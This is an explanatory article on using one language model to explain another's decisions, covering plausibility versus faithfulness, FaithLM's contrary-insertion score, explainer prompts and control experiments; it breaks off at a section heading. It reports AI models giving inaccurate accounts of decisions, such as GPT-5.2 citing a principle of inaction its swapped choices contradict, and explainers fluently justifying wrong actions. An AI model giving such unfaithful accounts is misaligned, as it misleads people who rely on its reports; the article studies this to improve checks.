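# Using one language model to explain another model's decisions: writing, scoring and refining explanations and explanation prompts

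## What it means for one language model to explain another's decision

A language model is a program that produces text one word or word fragment at a time. Many organisations now use language models to make or prepare decisions, for example when sorting messages, assessing applications or suggesting a diagnosis. The models often give no reasons for their answers. One way to get reasons is to give the question and the answer to a second language model and ask it why the first one answered as it did. The second model will almost always return a fluent explanation, but that explanation may not be true. Much of the research on the subject concerns how to check such explanations and how to get better ones.

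### The set-up

The usual notation comes from *FaithLM* (2024), a method for scoring and refining explanations. The target, *f*, is the model whose decision needs explaining. It receives an input *X* and gives an answer *Y* = *f*(*X*). The explainer, *g*, is a language model that reads *X*, *Y* and an instruction, then writes an explanation *E*. In the basic arrangement, the explainer has no access to the target's weights (the numbers that determine how the target behaves) or to the target's internal computations.

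The explainer *g* works post hoc, meaning that it starts writing after *Y* already exists. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls this order predict-then-explain and contrasts it with explain-then-predict, where a model writes its reasons first and then uses them to reach an answer. A post hoc explanation cannot have influenced the decision, as reasons written first can, so any connection between the two must have another source.

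In an example from FaithLM, the target model was asked where you would put coins if you wanted to bring them with you, and it chose "desk" from a list that included "purse". The explainer wrote that desks often have drawers or containers that can hold coins for a while, and added that a purse would be more practical. The explainer's job is to account for the target's answer, whether or not that answer is right. The remark about drawers attempts this, but the remark about the purse only corrects the target. The explainer also couldn't tell from the question and answer whether drawers had played any part in the target's choice.

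Two further roles appear once people start testing and improving explanations. A predictor is a person or model that reads an explanation and guesses what the target will answer to some other input. A critic is a model that comments on an explanation so that the explainer can rewrite it. In Wang, Anikina and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Refine*, the critic supplies both feedback and a suggested explanation of its own, and the original writer revises with both in view. One model can fill several roles, and when the target explains its own answer the literature speaks of self-explanation. (Anyone who goes on to read FaithLM should know that its appendix uses "predictor" for the target.)

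### Why anyone would ask a second model

The practical reason to use a language model as the explainer is that companies offer many models only through an interface that accepts and returns text. Older explanation techniques often need more access than this. Some trace an answer back through the network's internal calculations to the input words that mattered, which Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, consider nearly impossible for models that are both huge and proprietary. An explainer that needs only the question and the answer works on any model, so an outside auditor, who usually has no more access than a paying customer, can use it.

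*Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) names two groups who want explanations. End users need some idea of when to trust an answer, and developers need to find biases and faults. People affected by a decision are a third group, and in Europe they have some legal right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month contract by a mobile operator because an automated assessment had rated the customer's credit as too poor. The court held that the customer was owed an account of the "procedure and principles actually applied". Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, but telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. The European Commission's *Article 86* page describes a related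 right under the EU's AI Act to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in certain high-risk decisions.

The Austrian case was about credit scoring, but the words "actually applied" are also relevant to language models. They rule out an explanation that gives a good reason the system could have had but didn't.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

In an invented example, a landlord uses a language model, the target, to sort repair requests into urgent and routine. A tenant writes that water is coming through the kitchen ceiling and asks for someone to come today. The target answers "urgent" because of the word "today". Without that word, it labels the same leak routine, and with it, a squeaking door becomes urgent. A second model, the explainer, writes that the target treated the request as urgent because a leak through a ceiling can reach the wiring and bring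 down plaster. Most landlords would accept this explanation, although it gives the wrong reason for the target's answer.

The explanation is then plausible but not faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. An explanation can also be faithful but not plausible. "The model reacted to the word *today*" would be a faithful explanation, but a landlord might well find it hard to believe.

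Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this, probably rightly, that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading explanations. If people knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility, however carefully they rate. Comparison with golden explanations, the reference texts (mostly human-written) that come with some datasets, is doubtful for a similar reason, because those texts record why a person would give the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so every method will eventually fail a strict test. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs.

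Language models are good at writing plausible explanations for reasons that have little to do with the model being explained. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this ability to training on a vast range of human writing and then on human feedback, which together teach a model what written reasoning looks like. An explainer trained on thousands of accounts of water damage can justify the answer "urgent" without any information about the model that gave it.

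Even a highly skilled explainer cannot determine a target's reasons from one input and output alone. Imagine a second target that does take water damage into account and also answers "urgent" to the tenant's message. The explainer is given the same *X* and *Y* for both targets, so it has no basis for writing different explanations, although the true reasons differ. The two targets differ in how they behave on other inputs, such as the same message without "today". Without this information, an explainer can be right only by luck or by a good prior guess about how such models tend to work.

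A convincing but false explanation is most dangerous when somebody acts on it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason for it, and assumes the model used that reason. In this situation, such an explanation may be worse than none.

Strong models produce such falsehoods too, even about themselves. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to drive straight on. It explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve and kill the men. A principle of inaction cannot account for both choices, but nobody could have caught this by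 reading the first explanation, which is sensible on its own.

### One decision or many

Refinement can improve a single explanation or the standing instruction that tells the explainer to write explanations. To improve a single explanation, the explainer tries again on the same decision. In FaithLM, it sees its earlier attempts and their scores when it does so. The standing instruction is called the explanation trigger prompt, and is unrelated to the hidden triggers that attackers plant in models. FaithLM scores a prompt by averaging the scores of the explanations it produces over a sample of decisions.

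The choice between refining an explanation and refining a prompt depends partly on how much work each takes. A refined explanation of the decision about the leaking ceiling doesn't help with tomorrow's broken boiler, so the whole process has to be repeated. Refining a prompt takes more work, since each candidate has to be tried on many decisions, but each later request then needs only one call to the explainer. It is also possible to do both.

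Zhao and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which concern one output for one input, from global ones, which concern how the model works overall. Even the best explanation prompt, run on a thousand repair requests, produces a thousand local explanations, each covering one decision. A rule such as "The target marks a request as urgent whenever it contains the word *today*" covers many decisions, and a single request that contained the word but was marked routine would refute it.

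*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) shows that a model can follow a rule and still fail to state it. The researchers built classification tasks from simple known rules, picked out models that classified correctly on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of input, and asked those models to state the rule. GPT-3 completely failed on 7 of 10 rules, even after extra training on correct explanations. GPT-4 did much better. Both models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

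A local explanation still has implications for other cases, and these make it possible to test. If the target marked the ceiling leak as urgent because leaks damage wiring, it should also mark a leak above a fuse box as urgent, whether or not the tenant writes "today".

### The objection that explanations are only more text

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the reasons a model gives for its own output are not explanations. When someone asks a model to explain an output *O*, producing the explanation *E* is "simply another execution of the language model". The model again predicts one piece of text after another, this time in response to a request for reasons. A real explanation of the mechanism would draw on the training data, the weights or the internal activity that produced *O*, but *E* cannot reflect these because the model has no access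 to them when it writes *E*. Sarkar argues that asking for the answer and the reasons in one prompt may well improve the answer, but still does not ground the reasons in the mechanism.

Sarkar proposes the word "exoplanations" for such texts, because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe. They can also mislead people in practice. The New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which told them the cases were real. Sarkar still thinks exoplanations can be useful for prompting readers to think critically, provided that the system discloses what they are.

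Sarkar's argument is aimed at self-explanation. It seems stronger when applied to an outside explainer, which never ran the computation in question and so has even less to go on. But it is weaker in one respect, because part of Sarkar's complaint is that users mistake *E* for a model's report on its own computation, and an outside explainer's text is more obviously a hypothesis about another model.

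The usual reply is that a hypothesis can be true whatever its origin. Mayne and colleagues hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. By that standard, the source of *E* matters less than whether the predictions it implies are correct. When they gave predictors the self-explanations of 18 models, prediction improved for all 18. They caution that this does not by itself show that the explanations contain the true criteria, because any sensible text might help a predictor by supplying context.

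Sarkar's own examples support the reply, because they include LIME among the explanations that count as properly grounded. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour on inputs close to the one in question. It uses the target's answers but not its weights. If that is enough grounding, an explanation repeatedly tested against the target's behaviour has some grounding too. Sarkar still seems to be right about the explainer's first attempt, which has no such grounding because it hasn't been tested.

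In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe a network's internal features and the effects of particular input words, using descriptions from existing interpretability tools as the correct answers. This supplies some of the link to the mechanism that Sarkar finds missing, but it requires access to the network's internals, which the basic arrangement does not need.

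The strength of the objection depends on whether faithfulness involves more than behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg identify an assumption behind many tests, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If this is true, watching what the target does can in principle settle whether an explanation is faithful. But if two different procedures could give the same answers everywhere, such tests can't fully establish how the target reasons. Sun argues that nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy, and that it remains unclear whether some current tests measure faithfulness or only the model's consistency with itself. Behaviour may be enough for the refused phone customer, who wants to know what would have changed the result. It is less clearly enough for a developer who needs to know what the model will do on inputs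 unlike any tried before.

### How the methods developed

Sun traces the predict-then-explain design to Camburu and colleagues in 2018 and Rajani and colleagues in 2019, who trained models on explanations written by people. Jacovi and Goldberg objected in 2020 that such training favours plausible explanations and does not guarantee faithful ones. Large models later made special training unnecessary because they could produce explanations from a prompt, and by 2023 Zhao and colleagues could cite language models that explained other machine-learning models' predictions after the fact. In 2024, FaithLM refined explanations against a faithfulness score, and Cross-Refine added a separate critic. The methods from 2025 and 2026 that Sun reviews give the explainer measurements of which input words mattered, or train it on contrasts between faithful and unfaithful explanations. These methods still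 rely on proxy measures for feedback, so a higher score does not guarantee that an explanation more closely matches what the target model computed.

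## Writing the first explanation prompt

FaithLM starts refinement from a prompt written by a person. The prompt gives the explainer its task and the material to work from. Careful wording can keep the explainer on task, but the material probably matters more for whether the explanation is true, since many different reasons could fit a single question and answer.

### What the instruction guards against

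FaithLM's initial trigger prompt, which the method can later rewrite automatically, is three sentences followed by the question and the target's answer. The first sentence requests "objective explanations of why the model generates the answers". One template in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) sets a different task, instructing a language model to explain "why this predicted answer is correct". A model following this instruction has to defend the answer even when it is wrong, and can do so from knowledge of the subject without considering the target.

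FaithLM's opening sentence also tells the explainer to work "based on your thoughts", which fits poorly with "objective". This wording encourages the explainer to supply its own reasoning, although the explainer has little else to offer because the prompt contains only a question and an answer.

The next sentence tells the explainer to give the model's reason "no matter if it is wrong or correct". This is meant to stop the explainer from correcting wrong answers. The prompt does not include whether the answer was right, so the explainer can only rely on its own judgment. In one FaithLM example, the target had to say why cinema tickets had sold out and chose "It was opening day for the movie". The dataset marks this as wrong and gives poor reviews as the correct cause, which looks like a labelling mistake. The explainer wrote that opening days draw high demand and did not correct the answer.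 This single example suggests that an explainer starts correcting when it disagrees with the target, regardless of how the dataset marks the answer.

The last sentence forbids the explainer from answering the question or suggesting how to answer it better. When the target was right, it is hard to tell whether the explainer has answered the question itself. In a second version of the coins example from the previous section, the target gave the right answer, "purse". The explainer wrote that people carry purses around and that purses have compartments for small items. It could have written the same text as a hypothesis about the target or as its own answer to the question.

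### From explaining to correcting

The difference shows when the target is wrong, as in the first version, where it chose "desk". The explainer's sentence about drawers is a guess, but it supports the target's answer. The next sentence begins with "However" and argues for the purse, so the explainer is now correcting the answer instead of explaining it. The prompt forbids this, but FaithLM presents the text as a result of its refinement process, so neither the ban nor the scoring removed the correction.

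One way to recognise the slide is to check which answer each sentence supports, since drawers are a reason to say "desk" but practicality is a reason to say "purse". It also helps to imagine that the target had answered differently. The remark about the purse would be just as true if the target had chosen "wishing well", another option on the list, so it doesn't help explain why the target chose "desk".

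Judgemental words are another sign. One target answered that a child who tested electricity would "cause fire", when the right answer was "shock". The explainer wrote that the model had "likely incorrectly associated" electricity with fire and had "failed to comprehend" the dangers of electrical contact. Without the verdicts, the only usable hypothesis is that the target links electricity with fire.

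The slide can also happen when the explainer has much better material. In *Explaining Explanations using Large Language Models*, Lungu and Trăușan-Matu (2025) had ChatGPT, Claude and LLaMA explain the decisions of DistilBERT, a small language model that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Two older techniques, LIME and SHAP, scored each word by how far it had pushed the label one way or the other, and the explainers turned those scores into prose. On some reviews that DistilBERT had mislabelled, Claude built its explanation around the words that supported the correct label. When told what DistilBERT had actually predicted, Claude corrected the prediction it had named but left the reasons almost unchanged. The researchers did not see this with ChatGPT or LLaMA.

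The five prompts in that study had places for the review and the word scores but none for the target's prediction, so stating the prediction is an obvious precaution. Claude's revised explanation shows that this may not be enough. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu added their fifth prompt because the explainers kept making side comments. It told the explainers to interpret the data objectively, give no personal reasons and offer no opinion of the review. The researchers report that it only partly worked. They read the outputs by hand and give no failure rates, so it is hard to tell how much the extra wording helped.

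An explainer can also make the opposite mistake and present a bad decision as sensible. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) gave three explainers 20 cases each in which an automated agent had taken a demonstrably wrong action. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each fluently justified the action in 16 cases and Gemini in 19, a difference too small to rank them. The explainers got the figures right but described the wrong action as caution about costs or as a way to smooth demand.

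FaithLM's wording doesn't prevent this, because it asks for reasons whether or not the answer is right. A reader who also needs to know whether the decision was good should probably get that from a separate prompt, because asking for both at once is likely to let the verdict influence the reasons.

### What the explainer has to work with

An explainer given only one decision mostly relies on general knowledge. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, measured how poor the resulting explanations can be. Two conventional statistical models used 24 features, such as credit grade and home ownership, to predict whether borrowers would default. The researchers gave GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a borrower's details, the predicted risk and the actual outcome of the loan, and asked each explainer to name the four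 features that mattered most.

On average, between 6% and 23% of the features the explainers named were among the true top four. Picking four features at random would score about 17%. For the simpler target, a logistic regression (which adds up weighted features), Claude and Gemini scored 6% and 7%. An explainer has to be systematically wrong to score below chance, and these two presumably relied on assumptions about credit risk that did not hold for the target.

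The results are much better when the explainer can see how the target behaves on similar inputs. Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Explainers*, made small random changes to the input being explained and recorded the target's outputs. They put 16 of these input-output pairs in the prompt and asked GPT-4 to rank the features that drove the output. In their sample prompts, the features are called A, B, C and so on, so the explainer can't guess from the names. In the earlier landlord example, the prompt would include many versions of the tenant's message, some without the word "today".

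The models to be explained were logistic regressions and small neural networks, applied to data about blood donors, criminal defendants, card holders and incomes. A logistic regression has readable weights, so the researchers could check the answers directly. With detailed guidance in the prompt, GPT-4's top features agreed with the true ones at a rate of 0.65 to 0.88, depending on the dataset. GPT-4 scored 0.88 on the blood-donor data, compared with 0.50 for random choice, and 0.76 on the defendant data, compared with 0.31. LIME was almost perfect on all four datasets, so using a language model did not improve accuracy.

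A neural network's weights can't be read in this way, so Kroeger and colleagues perturbed the features that the explainer had named and measured how much the prediction changed. In the three-layer network trained on the defendants' data, the prediction changed by 0.146 when they perturbed GPT-4's features, 0.149 for LIME's and 0.092 for random ones.

The study also included a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) that classified reviews by sentiment. The nearby cases here were copies of a review with some words removed. On Amazon reviews, removing the words GPT-4 named changed the prediction by 0.41, compared with 0.30 for random words. On film reviews, the changes were 0.33 and 0.29, a difference within the margin of error, while removing the words LIME picked changed the prediction by 0.49. This is the closest the study comes to explaining a language model, and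 the evidence is mixed.

Several details of the prompt made a difference:

- GPT-4 did better when each nearby case appeared as a change (how far each feature had moved, and whether the output had flipped) than when it appeared as raw values. The explainer then had no subtraction to do.
- Instructions to rate each feature from 0 to 100 and slot it into a running ranking raised agreement with the true features by about 7% over a plain request to think about the question.
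- Adding more cases eventually made the explanations less faithful, possibly because GPT-4 handled long prompts badly. It is an old model, and current ones may not have this problem.
- With the plain prompt, GPT-4 named the defendants' single most important feature correctly in about 1% of cases, against 99% for the blood donors. Several features mattered almost equally, and GPT-4 had listed them in alphabetical order.

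Past decisions are less useful when they are not chosen to isolate what matters. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to explain the moves of simulated rescue workers. Some workers cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first. The researchers gave GPT-4 either the current situation alone, a sample of the worker's earlier moves, or a short list of rules from a decision tree they had trained to imitate the worker.

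In situations where both kinds of worker would make the same move, GPT-4 identified the exploring strategy in none of 20 cases when given the situation alone, and in none when also given earlier moves. When given the rules, it succeeded in 90%. Without them, it assumed that a rescue worker would behave as people expect rescue workers to. Earlier moves did help with workers who cleared rubble at once and were still some way from their goal, raising the success rate from 25% to 75%. But they sometimes led to more invented facts than the situation alone, and the 29 people in the accompanying user study could not reliably spot the inventions.

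The prompt can include worked examples, which are finished explanations of other decisions. In the credit study, Geng and colleagues added two borrowers and their correct feature rankings to the prompt. GPT-4-turbo's score rose from 20% to 52% for the logistic regression, but only from 21% to 38% for XGBoost, the more complex target. Two examples reveal a good deal about a logistic regression because it weighs each feature the same way for every borrower, whereas XGBoost combines features differently from one borrower to the next.

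The examples also have to be right. Kroeger and colleagues found that four examples were enough for GPT-4 to imitate whichever explanation technique had produced them. On the defendants' data, its explanations scored 0.99 for faithfulness after examples from LIME and 0.67 after examples from SHAP, almost exactly what each technique scored by itself.

Examples may also narrow the gap in faithfulness between explanations of right and wrong answers. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) had models decide whether two records describe the same thing and then explain their decisions. Claude 4.6's explanations were much less faithful when its decision was wrong, by 0.47 on the study's measure. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced the gap to 0.09. ChatGPT-5 and LLaMA 3.1 had almost no gap even without examples.

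### Turning importance scores into prose

If another technique has already measured which features mattered, the explainer only has to report the result. When Geng and colleagues had three models copy a supplied ranking, the models made only one error in 3,000 outputs, changing "past 2 years" to "past 2 months" in one feature. Writing readable prose is harder, and the most detailed study of it is *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024). *Explingo* explains conventional models rather than language models. These predict house prices, students' results, whether mushrooms are poisonous and whether PDF files contain malware.

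Explingo has two parts, both running on GPT-4o. The prompt for one of them, the Narrator, contains a list of features with their values and SHAP scores, a note on how to read the list, and a line on what the target model predicts. Given a living area of 2,090 square feet with a score of 16,382, the Narrator might write that the living space adds about $16,400 to the predicted price. The prompt can also include a few narratives that the user has written by hand to show the style they want.

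The Grader checks each narrative against the scores it describes, looking for inaccurate statements and missing features. It also compares the narrative's style with up to five hand-written samples, and a formula gives shorter narratives higher grades. Zytek and colleagues tuned the Grader's prompts on 50 hand-labelled narratives for accuracy and another 50 for completeness, until it matched the human labels 96% of the time on each. Early versions marked narratives as inaccurate for leaving out some values, and missed errors where a narrative gave the right number but the wrong direction.

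The team then generated 2,197 narratives with 13 versions of the Narrator's prompt. The table shows the average grades for four of those versions, out of 4 for each quality.

| Samples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Style | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 | 11.32 |
| One hand-written | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 | 14.17 |
| Five hand-written | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 | 13.71 |
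| One hand-written, three generated | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 | 15.03 |

The generated samples were narratives that the Grader had already given full marks for accuracy, completeness and style. Without samples, the narratives were accurate but long-winded. Adding samples improved the style but made the narratives somewhat less accurate. Zytek told MIT News, in *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language*, that adding written style guidelines also made errors more likely.

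The table may overstate the loss of accuracy, because some of the errors were the Grader's. One set of samples used phrases such as "the larger file size", but the Grader had no information about typical file sizes, and every narrative in that style scored zero for accuracy in the two best settings. "Accurate" here means true to the SHAP scores, so if SHAP misjudged the target, a perfect narrative repeats the mistake. Accuracy in this sense also doesn't measure whether the narratives help anyone predict the target's behaviour.

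Leaving out the numbers makes an explanation easier to read but harder to check. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu told their explainers not to mention values. In a test where the values were visible, ChatGPT named one phrase as the most influential, with a score of -0.174, and then cited another with a score about twice as large, a contradiction no reader could have noticed without the numbers.

### Writing for a particular reader

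A developer and a refused customer need different explanations of the same decision. In *Scenarios and Approaches for Situated Natural Language Explanations*, Qiu, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) compared ways to prompt a language model for explanations suited to different audiences. They collected 100 statements, such as "Educational technology can be meaningful", and wrote a short explanation of each for three audiences, for example students, teachers and parents. They tested three kinds of prompt: 12 fixed templates, prompts that a language model wrote for the task, and prompts with worked examples. The statements are general claims rather than a model's decisions, so the results apply to the style of explanations but not to their faithfulness.

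The fixed templates varied in whether they named the audience, the audience's particular interest, or both. Naming both worked best, with an average similarity of 0.63 to the human-written text, compared with 0.60 for naming either alone. Opening with "You are a helpful assistant" lowered similarity from 0.64 to 0.59. The abstract describes model-written prompts favorably, but in the detailed results they did worse than the fixed templates that named both audience and interest. The model-written prompts tended to add requirements nobody had asked for, such as a discussion of a problem's potential consequences.

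Worked examples raised similarity to 0.77 but barely improved a second score, which measures whether an explanation is more similar to the text for its own audience than to the texts for the other two. An explanation equally similar to all three would score 1.10, and lower is better. Prompts with examples scored 1.03, and the average prompt scored 1.04. The examples seem to have taught the models what the human-written texts looked like but little about the audience. Length also distorted the comparison. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to the length of its explanations. They averaged 422 words, while the human-written ones averaged about 30.

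Changing the audience for an explanation of a model's decision can change its factual claims as well as its tone. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) had language models explain product recommendations to different readers. The explanations for lay readers described features that the recommended item shared with the user's preferences. Those for readers who knew the technology often mentioned methods such as collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users liked. Mentioning a method makes a claim about how the recommender works, which could be false even when the lay version is true, so each version needs its own check.

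## Scoring an explanation by inserting its opposite

When an explanation names words in the input, anyone can check it by deleting those words and asking the target again. In the landlord example, deleting "today" from the tenant's message changes the label from urgent to routine, so the explanation "The model reacted to the word *today*" passes. *FaithLM* writes this older test as

Fidelity = *f*(*X*) − *f*(*X* \ *I*)

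where *I* is the set of important words and *X* \ *I* is the input without them. The bigger the drop, the more the answer depended on those words.

Deletion doesn't work when the reason is general knowledge. In FaithLM's example, the question is whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. The target answers no, and the explanation is that similar poles push each other away. The question doesn't contain this law, so there is nothing to delete. Removing "magnets" or "positive pole" would only make the question incoherent, so a changed answer wouldn't show why the target gave the original one.

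Deletion has problems even with explanations that do pick out words. *ICE*, a framework for testing such explanations, altered the inputs of seven language models in several ways. Estimates of faithfulness differed by up to 44 percentage points depending on the method, and deletion usually inflated them on short texts.

### The score, step by step

FaithLM adds text to the input instead of removing it. The added text contradicts the explanation of the target's first answer, and the target then answers again.

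1. The explainer writes an explanation, *E*, of the target's answer to the question *X*.
2. A language model writes the contrary explanation, ¬*E*. In FaithLM's experiments this is the same model as the explainer. Its prompt contains the explanation and a request for a sentence with the opposite meaning, but neither the question nor the answer.
3. The researcher puts ¬*E* in front of the question and asks the target again.
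4. The researcher records whether the answer has changed.

The score is

*S* = *f*(*X*) − *f*(*X* | ¬*E*)

The subtraction requires *f* to be a number, such as the probability that the target assigns to its original answer. If a target gave "no" a probability of 0.90 at first and 0.15 after reading the contrary (invented figures), the score would be 0.75. FaithLM reports its results as the share of answers that flip, so a single explanation scores either 1 or 0. Counting flips requires only the target's answers, so it also works with the many commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities.

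In the magnet example, the full explanation is that each magnet has a positive and a negative pole, and that similar poles push each other away. The contrary keeps the first half and changes the second, so that similar poles "pull each other closer". With this sentence in front of the question, the target changes its answer from no to yes. The explanation therefore scores 1 and counts as faithful under FaithLM.

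When it wrote the contrary, the model denied the law of magnetism but not the claim that each magnet has two poles. That was sensible, but the prompt doesn't specify which part to deny. If an explanation makes three claims, its score may depend on which one the model contradicts. Scoring one claim at a time would avoid this.

### Are the contraries really opposites?

FaithLM checked the contraries on 100 sampled items each from ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, and COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. It compared each explanation with its contrary using two natural-language-inference classifiers, which label whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or has no bearing on it. The classifiers labelled up to 86% of the ECQA pairs and up to 82% of the COPA pairs as opposite in meaning, so even on the best figures, about one contrary in six was not an opposite. Such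 failures probably lower the score, since an irrelevant sentence is unlikely to change the target's answer.

FaithLM suggests that explanations from a simpler method, which asks a model once for its reasons, are more likely to lead to irrelevant contraries. If so, part of the difference in score between those explanations and FaithLM's refined ones comes from how the contraries were written.

A contrary can also pass the classifiers' check and still spoil the test. In the electricity example from the previous section, the target chose "cause fire" when the right answer was "shock". According to the contrary that FaithLM prints for this case, the model correctly predicted that testing electricity would not cause a fire and understood that contact can cause a shock. This rules out the target's answer and supplies the right one. If the target then switches to "shock", the most likely reason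 is that it has just read the answer.

In the version of the coins example where the target chose "purse", the contrary has a similar fault. It denies the answer, that a purse is a good place for coins, instead of the reason, that people carry purses around. A contrary that denied the reason would be something like "People usually leave their purses at home". A better prompt would show the contrary writer the answer options and forbid it to mention any of them.

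One measure in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) resembles FaithLM's test and has this problem by design. A model rewrites the explanation to support a different answer, and the original explanation again scores better if the target changes its answer. Such a change is even less surprising here, because the target reads an argument for a particular new answer.

### Credulous and stubborn targets

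The 2026 version of *FaithLM* defines faithfulness through this test, so contradicting a faithful explanation should shift the prediction. It also reports a theoretical analysis concluding that the score is a "sound and discriminative estimator" of faithfulness. But even if contradicting a faithful explanation always flips the prediction, contradicting an unfaithful one may sometimes flip it too. Inferring faithfulness from a flip therefore requires assuming that contradicting a reason the target model never used would have left its answer unchanged.

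The magnet example casts doubt on this assumption. The inserted sentence, "Similar poles pull each other closer", nearly states the answer, so a target that treats its prompt as true will now say yes, regardless of why it first said no. The original no might have come from the law that similar poles repel, or from a learned pattern that quiz questions beginning with "Can" usually have the answer no. The explanation scores 1 in both cases, although it is faithful only in the first.

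*FaithLM* may have measured the wrong decision, and a distinction in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) helps show why. Reasoning is causally faithful if the answer depended on it, whereas a post hoc explanation can only be explanatorily faithful, meaning that it describes the decision accurately. The contrary test measures the causal effect of a text on a second decision, but the explanation is a claim about the first decision, which the target made without that text.

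How much this matters depends on how readily targets accept false premises. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) studied questions with premises that contradicted what the models had learned. Some answers ignored the premise and others relied on it too heavily. Both failures persisted across different prompts and after further training.

Newer models seem to follow false input readily, at least when their task is to report it. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had language models write texts from true and altered data on Czech and Slovak topics. A judge model, selected for its agreement with human raters, scored the texts from altered data only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than those from true data. Another judge found a gap three to four times as large, which is still small. This is only indirect evidence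 that targets in a contrary test would follow false input, because writing up supplied data differs from answering a question.

The opposite error, in which a faithful explanation scores 0, can occur when the target relies more on its own knowledge than on the prompt. It may have answered no to the magnet question because similar poles repel, and still answer no after reading the contrary. The same error can occur when the target had two good reasons for its answer and the contrary denies only one.

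Some reasons also cannot be contradicted by a statement. In the landlord example, a natural contrary of the faithful explanation is "The word *today* does not make a request urgent". If the target reacts to the word automatically, it will probably still answer "urgent", because the word now appears twice in the input. The deletion test handles this case correctly. Contradiction is better suited to reasons that work as premises, such as a law of physics, and deletion to reasons that lie in the wording of the input. It would make sense to run both tests on an unfamiliar target.

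### Comparing the flip rate with controls

A high score may have little to do with the target, as an invented example shows. Suppose a researcher has explanations for 200 of a target's answers, and inserting their opposites into the target's prompts flips 140 of those answers, for a score of 0.70. The researcher then finds a different model that gave the same 200 answers and has an explainer write explanations for that model. Inserting the opposites of these new explanations into the first target's prompts flips 130 answers, for a score of 0.65. Only 0.05 of the original 0.70 is then specific to explanations of the first target.

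Even those 10 extra flips might be luck. Suppose 120 answers flipped with both kinds of contrary, 20 only with the target's own and 10 only with the borrowed ones. If the two kinds were equally effective, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would still occur about one time in ten.

To make the borrowed explanations specific to the other model, the explainer needs information about how that model behaves, such as the nearby cases that Kroeger and colleagues put in their prompts. It also helps if the other model is known to decide differently, because a small gap would not count against the explanations if both models had the same reasons.

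The researcher could run further controls on the same 200 questions. The results below are invented too.

| Text inserted before the question | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same question again) | 8 |
| The original explanation, unchanged | 12 |
| An unrelated false statement | 16 |
| The contrary of the other model's explanation | 130 |
| The contrary of this target's explanation | 140 |

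Asking the same question again shows how many answers change by chance. *FaithLM* runs its target models at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, which adds some randomness to the output, so a few of the changes may have nothing to do with the contrary.

Inserting the original explanation should not change the target model's answer. If it does, something is wrong with the explanation or with the method of inserting text. In the coins example, the explanation for "desk" said that a purse would be more practical, so inserting it as written might well change the answer to "purse". If inserting the opposite explanation also changes the answer, that change is poor evidence for the original explanation.

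Inserting an unrelated false statement before the magnet question, such as "Penguins live in the Arctic", shows how much any added falsehood affects the target model. This is a weak control because the statement has no bearing on the question. A false statement on the same topic, such as "All magnets are made of wood", is a stricter control.

Inserting the opposite of the golden explanation tests whether the score measures anything specific to the target model. If this changes about as many of the target's answers as inserting the opposite of the explainer's text, the score mainly reflects how relevant a statement is to the question. This control makes sense only for questions the target answered correctly, because golden explanations support the correct answer.

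The 2024 version of FaithLM compares its explanations with those from two other methods but reports none of these controls. *ICE* shows why a baseline matters for explanations that pick out words. It compared each explanation with random selections of a matching kind and tested whether the difference could be due to chance. In a third of the combinations it tried, the explanations did worse than the random selections.

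### Tests on models with known reasons

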